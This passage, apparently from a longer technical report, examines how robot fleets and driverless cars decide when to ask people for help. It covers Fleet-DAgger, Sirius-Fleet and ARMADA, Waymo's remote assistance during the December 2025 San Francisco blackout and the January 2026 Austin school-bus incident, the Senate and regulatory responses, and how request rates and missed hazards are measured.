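In the experiments, the reward is the number of completed tasks, and human time is measured in hundreds of timesteps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

Suppose two people and five robots complete 40 tasks with 400 timesteps of help. Their score is 2/5 × 40/(1 + 4) = 3.2. If they complete only 30 tasks but use 200 timesteps of help, the score rises to 2/5 × 30/(1 + 2) = 4.0. The first result would still be better for a warehouse that needs all 40 tasks done.

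The factor M/N makes this a measure of effort per person. If four people shared the same 400 timesteps of help, the score for 40 tasks would double to 6.4, although the warehouse would have twice as many people to pay. The measure also leaves out the time people take to switch between robots, which the model sets to zero. In the ThriftyDAgger comparisons, that time could determine which method burdened people least.

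### A hundred simulated robots and four real arms

In the main simulations, 10 trained programs stood in for human supervisors of 100 robots. The robots learned one of three tasks over 10,000 timesteps: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, or turning a cube in a robotic hand. For all three, C.U.R. had the highest return on human effort and the most completed tasks during training. Its return was up to 8.8 times that of the other rules.

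Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 timesteps, with people available only for resets. Each cell shows the number of successes and then the number of hard resets, averaged over three training runs.

| Rule during training | Two legs | Four legs | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
| Random priority | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
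| EnsembleDAgger for fleets | 618 / 570 | 257 / 109 | 3,032 / 1,765 |
| ThriftyDAgger for fleets | – | – | 4,296 / 1,398 |
| C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |
| Supervisor program | 894 / 115 | 293 / 1 | 21,609 / 1,202 |

Random priority used about as much human time as C.U.R., produced a nearly as good policy for the two-legged robot, and produced a better one for the hand. It also beat the fleet version of EnsembleDAgger on both tasks. C.U.R.'s advantage during training therefore did not always come from choosing the robots whose corrections taught the policy most. Some of it probably came from getting failed robots back to work, since C.U.R. nearly eliminated idle time once resets had priority.

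Adding supervisors helped less as the team grew. On the two walking tasks, 100 robots completed about as many tasks with 50 supervisors as with 25. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort of the five team sizes tested, which ranged from 1 to 50. The return fell when supervisors could stop steering a robot after one timestep or had to continue for 20 or more.

In the physical test, four robot arms at two sites half a mile apart pushed cubes to target positions. Two members of the research team steered the arms over the internet and reset the cubes by hand. C.U.R. again did best on every measure, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that risk was harder to learn from images, and that uncertainty was less useful with real people, who may choose either of two equally good pushes.

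### Why the order depends on who else is waiting

C.U.R. scores each robot separately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which several software agents share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in its records or request from the person. The paper proved that no score that rates each agent separately can always put the right request first.

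In their example, task A is urgent and has a 75 percent chance of being resolved from the records. Task B is less urgent and has a 10 percent chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first, because the expected cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for starting with B. If task C, which only the person can resolve, is also waiting, starting with B is better, at 7.36 compared with 7.65, because the records will probably resolve A, which frees the person for C. A and B have not changed, so no fixed pair of scores could produce both orders.

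The same could happen in a robot fleet if some waiting robots can recover alone. But the differences in the example are small, so a simple ranking may often be good enough. Wang and colleagues propose estimating how much the two tasks in each pair delay each other. On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible. The method needs estimates of how likely each agent is to find its answer, and it assumes the person always answers correctly.

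The way a fleet is dispatched can also affect when robots ask for help. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated delivery robots using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a hospital. The robots need people to load, receive and clean them, so every delivery involves a call for help, however certain the robot is. A dispatcher that forecast the staff's work and tried to minimise delays started 46 percent of robot deliveries when no transport worker was free, compared with 18 percent for random dispatch. Sending a robot only when free staff could serve it halved the calls and reduced delays, mostly because the hospital used robots less. Delays were still shortest when people did all the transport without robots.

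### From Sirius to Sirius-Fleet

Sirius-Fleet has no rule for ranking requests that arrive together. It is designed to make each request earlier and more accurate. It grew out of Sirius, a human-gated system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) presented in *Robot Learning on the Job*. They chose human gating to ensure that tasks succeeded. Sirius's training gives extra weight to the supervisor's corrections and less to the robot's actions just before each takeover, since the supervisor evidently disapproved of them. The resulting policies beat earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on real robots.

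In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) used the same takeovers to teach a robot when to ask for help. They treated the moments before a takeover as examples of approaching failure, so the robot did not need to crash to collect them. A learned model predicts 200 possible futures, each ten timesteps long, and the robot asks for help when they look unfamiliar or likely to fail. After three rounds, the robot packed coffee pods in 92.5 percent of real-world runs with help available, compared with 57.5 percent for ThriftyDAgger with a similar number of interventions.

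Sirius-Fleet extends this method to many tasks with one policy and one world model. An encoder compresses each camera image into an embedding. A second network takes the last ten embeddings and predicts the next, then uses its own predictions to look further ahead. It includes a random element, which lets the robot sample 20 different futures from the same starting point. Either of two tests can then trigger a request:

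- **Predicted failure.** A classifier, trained on the moments before human takeovers, scores each future. The robot asks if the average score is too high.
- **Unfamiliarity.** The program groups the embeddings from earlier runs of the task into clusters. The robot asks if the predicted embeddings are, on average, too far from the nearest cluster centre.

A request calls a person to watch the robot, and the person then decides whether to take control.

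### Thresholds that loosen as the robot improves

After each round, the researchers retrain the failure classifier on the latest takeovers. The unfamiliarity threshold depends on how much of the task the robot already does alone. The program sets it at a percentile θ of the distances in held-out data, where

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2r)

and r is the share of the work done without human control. The paper prints the formula with the human share in place of r, but its plot and its description fit only the robot's share.

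If the robot does half the work alone, θ is 91.6, so about 8 percent of situations like those in the held-out data would exceed the threshold. At 90 percent autonomy, about 6 percent would. Even at full autonomy, about 5.5 percent would, so the robot would keep making some needless requests. ThriftyDAgger has the same weakness when it recomputes its limits from a fixed quantile. Unlike ThriftyDAgger, Sirius-Fleet starts out stricter on tasks the robot does badly, without anyone choosing a separate threshold for each task.

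### Success, workload and accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet over three rounds on 12 simulated tasks and 10 real ones, with five human operators. In the first round, people had to watch full-time because the triggers had no takeovers to learn from. In the next two, they watched only on request. Over the three rounds, autonomous success rose by 13 percent in simulation and 45 percent on real robots. With human help, the success rate stayed above 95 percent in both settings.

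Human workload fell relative to success. The researchers measured this with a simpler version of return on human effort:

success rate / (1 + H/T)

where H is the amount of human intervention and T is the total number of timesteps. On five simulated tasks, Sirius-Fleet had a higher return and a higher success rate with help than ThriftyDAgger, PATO and one other method. But H counts interventions, so it may leave out the time a person spends watching a robot that turns out not to need them.

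To check the triggers, a person watched complete runs and took over whenever the robot seemed unsafe. The table shows how well the triggers agreed with the person's takeovers, in percent.

| Simulated task | Unfamiliarity only | Predicted failure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug in a coffee machine | 85.1 | 87.0 | 99.4 |
| Moving an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
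| Turning off a microwave | 54.9 | 50.0 | 74.5 |
| Turning off a tap | 11.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Opening a double door | 42.8 | 63.3 | 78.4 |

Using both tests was better on every task, which suggests that they catch different problems. Agreement was still below half on the tap task. The percentages combine missed hazards with needless requests, and they are calculated as if the person's judgement were correct.

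### Where the prediction can be wrong

The world model gives people more time to respond. Sirius-Fleet can react to a problem before it occurs, such as a gripper closing beside the mug, whereas EnsembleDAgger reacts to the robot's current situation. The extra time is especially useful in a fleet, because the person may need to finish helping another robot first. However, Liu and colleagues did not report how many seconds of warning people received.

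The 2023 version timed its warnings only approximately. Of all the timesteps that either the robot or a person marked as errors, both marked only 21 to 32 percent, depending on the task. ThriftyDAgger's overlap was lower, at 4 to 20 percent. A low overlap is not necessarily bad, because an early warning comes before a person would notice the problem.

Averaging over futures can hide a serious but less likely failure. Suppose 4 of 20 futures have a failure score of 0.9 and the other 16 score 0.1. The average is 0.26, below the limit of 0.6 in the 2023 version, so the robot would continue despite a one-in-five chance of failing. Seo and Bajcsy's method avoids this because it judges each plan by a bad but plausible outcome.

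Sirius-Fleet also bases its predictions only on past images, while the 2023 version included the action the robot was about to take. The world model stays fixed while the policy changes. Since the world model learned largely from demonstrations, it might predict that a movement will continue normally when the current policy is about to make a mistake. Training on many tasks did reduce its prediction error, which was 24 to 63 percent lower than that of models trained on one task each.

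The system may also keep missing the same hazards from one round to the next. Once people watch only on request, nobody is there to take over when the triggers miss a failure. The steps before that failure then get no failure label, and retraining may teach the classifier that they were normal. Occasional periods of full-time watching would reveal such cases but use up some of the attention the system saves.

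Liu and colleagues consider Sirius-Fleet best suited to slow tasks where a person can easily correct errors by remote control. A few timesteps of warning might not be enough for a robot that moves quickly.

### Larger fleets since 2025

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) lets several robots work in parallel and puts their requests for help in a queue. The earliest request goes to the first free person, so a robot about to drop a mug could wait behind one that has stalled. The system compares a robot's run so far with every demonstration and requests help if even the closest match is too different. After a failure, the robot moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene.

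This trigger scored nearly 95 percent over four real tasks, averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. In a further comparison, it scored 94.5 percent on pouring marbles but only 80.2 percent on hanging a mug. It has no world model, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it reacts only after the robot has gone off course. It can also raise a false alarm when a successful grasp takes unusually long. Even so, ARMADA's share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, though ARMADA had started higher because moving back and resetting the scene takes extra human work.

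In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people with different jobs supervise twelve robots. One sat at a remote console and steered robots that needed help. The other walked among the robots, reset scenes and pressed a key when a robot seemed likely to fail. These key presses trained a predictor that could also call for a takeover. Over two rounds of training, the number of beakers the robots put into a refrigerator each hour rose from 10 to 42. Success rates on the four laboratory tasks reached 80 to 95 percent. The person at the console has less travel and switching to do, but someone still has to watch the robots all the time.

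Other recent fleet research focuses more on learning from shared experience than on deciding when to ask for help. *SOP* (2026) streams data and human interventions from a fleet to a central computer, and its performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots. One of its two training methods is HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to intervene. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots, using both their own attempts and human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95 percent on eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots without asking experts for additional actions. If that approach works widely, fleets may need fewer people to teach them, but someone will still need to respond when a robot gets stuck during a job.

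## Waymo's remote assistance in the 2025 blackout and the 2026 school-bus incident

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a far larger fleet than any of the research projects, and its cars request help while driving in traffic. This works only if someone is free to respond and the answer is right. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, too many cars requested help at once. In Austin a few weeks later, a car got a prompt but wrong answer about a school bus.

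### Questions and advice

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. The car sends a question to a remote agent, who can watch live video from its outside cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D view of what the car perceives. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, for example, the car may ask which lane they close. The agent can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path. On one blocked street, an agent guided a car into a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to let a truck through.

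Most remote agents can only advise the car. Its software stays in control and may reject the advice. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. The car keeps observing while it waits for help, since the obstacle may move away. If it still cannot continue, a roadside crew may have to retrieve it.

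Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

These figures set a rough upper limit on the amount of help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. The true average must be lower, because agents are not always busy and some deal with crashes. But the limit is consistent with either a short question on every ride or a long one on every tenth ride.

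The median one-way network delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend roughly a third to half a second in transit. The car also has to wait for a free agent to look at the scene and decide.

### An unpublished trigger

Waymo does not publish what triggers a request for help, so it is unknown how much the model's own uncertainty contributes. The trigger could be an uncertainty score like EnsembleDAgger's, a fixed rule for certain situations, a lack of progress, or some combination.

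Waymo's accounts leave it unclear whether its cars request help at unlit traffic lights because their models are uncertain or because people wrote a rule requiring it. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) described these requests as a cautious way of handling uncertainty. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* calls them a confirmation protocol that the company set up "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, which sounds more like a rule. Waymo may also use both triggers, as the office robot CoBot did.

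Outsiders don't know what triggers a request and have no record of requests, so they cannot work out how many hazards the cars miss or how many requests are needless. Even Waymo cannot always tell which requests are needless. It wrote in its filing that nobody can be certain a car needed the agent's help to proceed unless an expert reviews each stop.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote human agent to confirm that it should proceed, and waits at the intersection for the answer.

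The lights began to fail at about noon, and Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals during the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal. Responses slowed, and some cars remained stopped at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or recalling them to its depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met California's definition of a stoppage, a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total also includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers, so it does not measure how many cars were waiting for an agent.

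*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo blocked its path, and a public transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. The agency estimated that as many as 64 of the stoppages required someone to retrieve the car.

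Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for human help. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold.

The backlog of requests cannot explain every incident. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic when they reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge. The city says the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Its staff were too busy to record every incident, so the count of 42 is probably too low.

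### How the queue grows

Waymo has not said how many requests arrived or how long each answer took, so this example uses illustrative numbers. If all 70 agents are available and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes.

A car that joins the queue at that point waits more than four minutes for an agent (600 ÷ 140). Even if new requests then fall to 100 a minute, the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the queue. If each answer took 15 seconds, the same agents could handle 280 requests a minute, and no lasting backlog would form.

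In a real queue, a waiting car cannot reach the next intersection and ask for help there, which slows the queue's growth. But agents also have to help cars in other cities, and stopped cars can cause new problems around them. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests that drivers would go around one stalled Waymo, but that a few stacked up look dangerous.

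### Requests with a shared cause

On an ordinary day, most requests are unrelated. A confusing construction site in Phoenix does not affect whether a car in Los Angeles meets a blocked street. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once every half hour on average, or 100 requests a minute in total. If the requests are independent, the number in a given minute typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100. A minute with more than 140 would be very rare, and 70 agents would seem to be enough.

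In a blackout, hundreds of cars meet the same problem at nearly the same time, and they are likely to respond in the same way because they run the same software. In a larger fleet, unrelated requests for help arrive at a steadier overall rate, but a shared problem causes a bigger surge. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive.

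An event that prompts cars to ask for help can also slow the replies. A Waymo spokesperson said the outage had affected local connectivity and delayed some confirmations. After an earthquake, cars might face blocked roads and a failing network at the same time.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. When many requests have the same cause, marking the region should help more than hiring extra agents, because one piece of information can replace hundreds of separate answers. However, this works only for causes that Waymo has planned for, and a mistaken mark could mislead every car in the region.

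Before Waymo gave its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies might have poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many to handle. He noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so freeing one car might first require moving another. Rules like Fleet-DAgger's, which score each robot separately, would not account for this.

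Smith also questions whether a car that waits in this way is as autonomous as Waymo says. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which means the car must be able to reach a safe state without a human driver. Smith argues that Level 3 may be the better label if the car pauses in a traffic lane where a person would not.

Aurora describes a different response to unanswered requests. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that a driverless Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A late answer would then delay the truck without blocking a lane. At a crowded city intersection, though, a vehicle may have nowhere to pull over.

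San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies. It also wants public data on the number, length and location of stoppages. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the rule-making needed to address. The company had at first withheld the number of stoppages as confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but disclosed it three weeks later.

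### A right question and a wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The federal National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

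The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus, three of them before the Waymo sent its question, and there was no crash.

The car was right to ask for help, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The car had stopped and, before moving, asked about the fact its decision depended on. A test that scored only whether the car asked for help at the right time would count this as a success. KnowNo's guarantee would not cover a case like this because it assumes that the person answers correctly.

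Waymo's cars can reject advice, but this one did not. A car needs evidence against an answer to reject it. For example, its sensors can detect a child standing in front of it whatever the agent says. But this car had asked about the bus's signals, presumably because its software was uncertain about them, so it had little basis for overruling the agent. The ability to reject advice may therefore protect better against collisions than against mistakes about whether a traffic rule applies.

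The mistaken "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "No" to such questions, although this would use more staff time and lengthen the queue when requests surge.

The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No". *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, asks whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the error. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds would not explain it either, since the bus kept its stop arms out until after the car had passed.

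### School buses passed for another reason

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months, and a different fault caused at least some of the earlier cases. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, cars that were stopping or had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again too early. The software had classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved it to clear the path. This fault appeared with an August 2025 software release, and Waymo linked it to 12 traffic citations.

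The recall report describes this as a decision by the software and mentions no request for help. Better training for remote agents could not have prevented such an error, and a more sensitive trigger for requesting help could not have prevented the one on 12 January.

Waymo had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass school buses. In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified took place after the fix. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so it is still unclear how many of them involved a wrong answer from an agent. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA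 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The NTSB's investigation is also unfinished, and as of September the agency had not published a probable cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has added an incident from 25 March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

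Koopman also points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, while schools in Atlanta, where reports depend on someone seeing the car, recorded six. When a car passes a bus without asking for help, no agent is watching, and the error may be discovered only if someone outside the company records it.

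### The Senate inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Among other things, he asked how often their vehicles used remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and how often the human's input changed the vehicle's plan. All seven companies declined to say how often remote agents intervened.

Interiano replied for Aurora that the frequency "varies" and that the company was confident in its procedures. May Mobility wrote that its rate was changing continually as the technology improved, and that without standard definitions the companies' numbers would not be comparable and could mislead.

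This objection has some merit. One company might count every message and another only whole conversations, and a low rate could mean that a car is competent or that it fails to detect when it needs help. But these are reasons to define the measure, as California did for stoppages, and to publish it alongside errors. Even if the figure could not be compared across companies, it would help a regulator judge whether one company's staffing was keeping up with its fleet.

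The companies were more willing to discuss delays, and five gave figures. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports usual one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds for four of them, and only a worst case of 333 milliseconds for the fifth, Zoox. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice.

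Waymo's published medians measure only the delay in the connection, so they would be the same on a quiet day and during a backlog of hundreds of cars. They leave out the delay that mattered most in the blackout, which was the time from a vehicle's request until a person began to deal with it. Markey had asked for that time in his letter.

Every company also said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office considers the Austin incident a reason to doubt this. The report found that Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's licence but not an American one. Besides giving advice, Tesla's agents can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

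### Proposals for regulation

When his office published the findings on 31 March, Senator Edward J. Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He also promised a bill setting standards for agents' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting, but he does not appear to have introduced it yet.

In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced another federal proposal, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July had added to concern in the city.

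A bill in Washington, DC, would regulate staffing directly. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, describes a November 2026 version that would let the city set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to have a driver's licence. It would also cap each company at 200 vehicles.

A fixed ratio of agents to cars would not be enough to prevent a backlog. At Waymo's February ratio, 200 cars would have about five agents, who could answer ten requests a minute at 30 seconds each. If a blackout led half the cars to ask for help within five minutes, 20 requests would arrive each minute, twice the agents' capacity. The city would need a ratio based on the worst surge it wanted to withstand, or a rule about what cars must do while they wait.

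Waymo will probably need more agents. An October 2026 headline in Claims Journal mentions reported plans for a fleet of 20,000 cars. At that size, keeping February's ratio of agents to cars would require about 470 agents on duty at all times.

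## Intervention rates, missed hazards and human attention compared

Waymo and six other companies declined to tell a US senator how often their vehicles get help from remote staff. Researchers publish more about their robots, but the units differ between schemes. The table compares the main schemes. EnsembleDAgger's figures come from Oh and Matsubara, who tested its doubt-only version on a real robot arm.

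| Scheme | Trigger | How the threshold is set | What the person does | Request rate | Evidence on missed hazards | Measure of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | Networks disagree | By hand | Steers | 16.5 and 20.3 interventions per training session on two tasks | 59% and 60% of training runs failed despite available help | Number of interventions |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk of failure | Quantile chosen to fit a budget | Steers | 84 requests in 5,847 robot-controlled steps | 10 of 86 training runs failed despite available help | Handovers × time per handover |
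| KnowNo | More than one option left | Conformal calibration | Picks an option | 67% of kitchen trials | 13% of kitchen plans wrong despite available help | Share of steps or trials with a question |
| ConformalDAgger | Wide prediction interval | By hand, while labels adjust the interval | Steers | Human control at 20% of timesteps, 60% after the supervisor changed | 20–40% of the person's actions outside the interval after the change | Share of timesteps under human control |
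| Diff-DAgger | High diffusion loss | Quantile of the loss on training data | Finishes the task | Fired in 8–48% of successful runs | Did not fire in 0–32% of failed runs | Number of demonstrations |
| Uncertainty-aware policy steering | Several outcomes left, or only "none of the above" | Conformal calibration | Answers or demonstrates | Human input at 5–6% of steps | Failing action in 3 of 40 cup trials, 6 of 40 after learning | Share of steps, with a question counted as one |
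| Fleet-DAgger (C.U.R.) | Failure, disagreement or risk | By hand | Resets or steers | Limited by staff: 10 people for 100 robots | 289 hard resets among two-legged robots in 10,000 timesteps | Return on human effort |
| Sirius-Fleet | Predicted failure or unfamiliarity | Partly from the robot's share of the work | Watches, then steers if necessary | About 5.5% of familiar situations at full autonomy, by design | 45–99% agreement with a watching person | Success rate ÷ (1 + share of intervention) |
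| Waymo | Unpublished | Unpublished | Answers or suggests a path | Unpublished | School-bus violations recorded by outsiders | About 43 cars per agent on duty |

### Rates per step and per trial

ThriftyDAgger's robot asked for help at 1.4 percent of the steps it controlled, and KnowNo's kitchen robot asked in 67 percent of trials. Most of this nearly fiftyfold difference comes from measuring one rate per step and the other per trial. ThriftyDAgger's robot made 84 requests over 86 runs, or almost one per run, and controlled about 68 steps in each run. If each step had an independent 1.4 percent chance of a request, about 63 percent of runs would contain at least one, close to KnowNo's rate.

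Converting a percentage of steps into a percentage of runs requires knowing how the requests cluster. Ten requests in 100 runs of 50 steps come to 0.2 percent of steps, but they affect 10 percent of runs if each falls in a different run and 1 percent if all fall in the same one. Steps also differ in size, since a step in KnowNo can be a whole action, such as putting a bowl in the microwave, while a step in ThriftyDAgger is a small arm movement. A rate per hour would be easier to compare, but the published percentages don't include how long a step lasts.

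Even hourly rates would depend as much on the test as on the trigger. Half of the instructions in the policy-steering tests were ambiguous by design, so a good robot had to ask often. ThriftyDAgger's count comes from training, when the policy was still weak. The requests also take different amounts of work to answer, since KnowNo's user picks one option from a short list and Diff-DAgger's supervisor finishes the task. Only tests that run several triggers on the same tasks, as Cai and colleagues did in their driving simulation, can show which trigger produces the fewest requests.

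### Hazards that go uncounted

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field up to early 2022, including SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. It lists the measures that researchers use. For robots, these include reward, success rate, completion time, the joint performance of robot and human, and task-specific counts such as objects knocked over. For people, they include the number of interventions, time spent, workload and trust. The list has no measure of how often a robot needed help but did not ask for it.

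In later studies, Lee and colleagues counted the failed runs in which the robot never asked for help, and Podolinsky and colleagues also required the alarm to come before the failure. Such counts require letting the robot fail, because once a supervisor steps in and the run succeeds, nobody can tell whether the robot would have succeeded alone. *Physical AI* therefore recommends labelling failures and their early signs independently of the alarms, so that an alarm that led someone to prevent a failure is not counted as false.

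Most studies report the success rate with help available, which depends on both how good the robot is at its task and how well it judges when to ask. Suppose two robots each succeed in 95 of 100 runs with help, and help always works when they ask. Without help, the first would fail in 10 runs and the second in 50. The first has therefore missed half of its hazards (5 of 10) and the second a tenth (5 of 50). By the same arithmetic, KnowNo's kitchen robot left about a third of its wrong plans uncorrected, since 38 percent of plans were wrong without help and 13 percent with it.

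Success with help also includes lucky guesses, like KnowNo's choice of soda, and falls when a person answers a well-timed question wrongly.

*ASkDAgger* can measure missed hazards more directly. When its robot asks for help, it shows the teacher its planned action, which the teacher approves or corrects, so each answer shows whether the request was necessary. The robot also asks at random moments, so the teacher checks some actions the robot was confident about. The user can have the threshold for asking track sensitivity, the share of the robot's wrong plans that lead to a request.

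Random checks are informative only when a person checks many actions. If a robot acts confidently 1,000 times and a person checks 50 of those actions, finding two errors suggests about 40 in total. Finding none is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent. The method also works only for robots that choose among skills such as grasping or inserting, because a person can't review a plan for every small movement.

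The kind of hazard also matters. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with two detectors. One detects erratic behaviour by measuring how much the policy's planned actions change over time. The other detects a lack of progress by using a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is steadily doing something that won't complete the task. According to *Physical AI*, combining a consistency detector with a progress detector identified 18 percent more failures than either alone. Sentinel detects failures as they happen, so it may not leave a supervisor time to prevent them.

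### The arithmetic of rare hazards

Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, 10 of which are hazards. Its trigger catches 9 of them and fires wrongly on 1 percent of the other 9,990 steps. The number of requests is

9 + 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 109

Only 9 of the 109 requests, or about one in twelve, are needed, yet the trigger makes the right decision at 99 percent of steps. A robot that never asked for help would be right at 99.9 percent of steps and miss every hazard, so accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here.

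Half of the requests would be needed only if the trigger fired wrongly on no more than 0.09 percent of harmless steps. The share of requests that are needed also falls as the robot improves. If training removes nine of the ten hazards and the trigger stays the same, the robot still makes about 100 needless requests, now for a single hazard. The load on the human depends on the length of a step. At two seconds a step, 10,000 steps last about five and a half hours, so 109 requests come to about 20 an hour. At ten steps a second, they last 17 minutes, and nobody could answer 109 separate requests in that time.

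*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests software agents on programming and database tasks that each lack three to five pieces of information. The agent discovers these gaps only as it works. The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines the share of the agent's questions that were useful with the share of gaps it asked about, so an agent can't raise its score just by asking about everything. Training on a reward based on Ask-F1 increased both shares and the number of tasks completed.

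Applied to the example above, a standard F1 score would be

2 × 9 / (2 × 9 + 100 + 1) ≈ 0.15

where 100 is the number of needless requests and 1 the number of missed hazards. The formula gives both errors the same weight, which might suit a programming assistant but not a driverless car.

### Whether acting on an alarm pays

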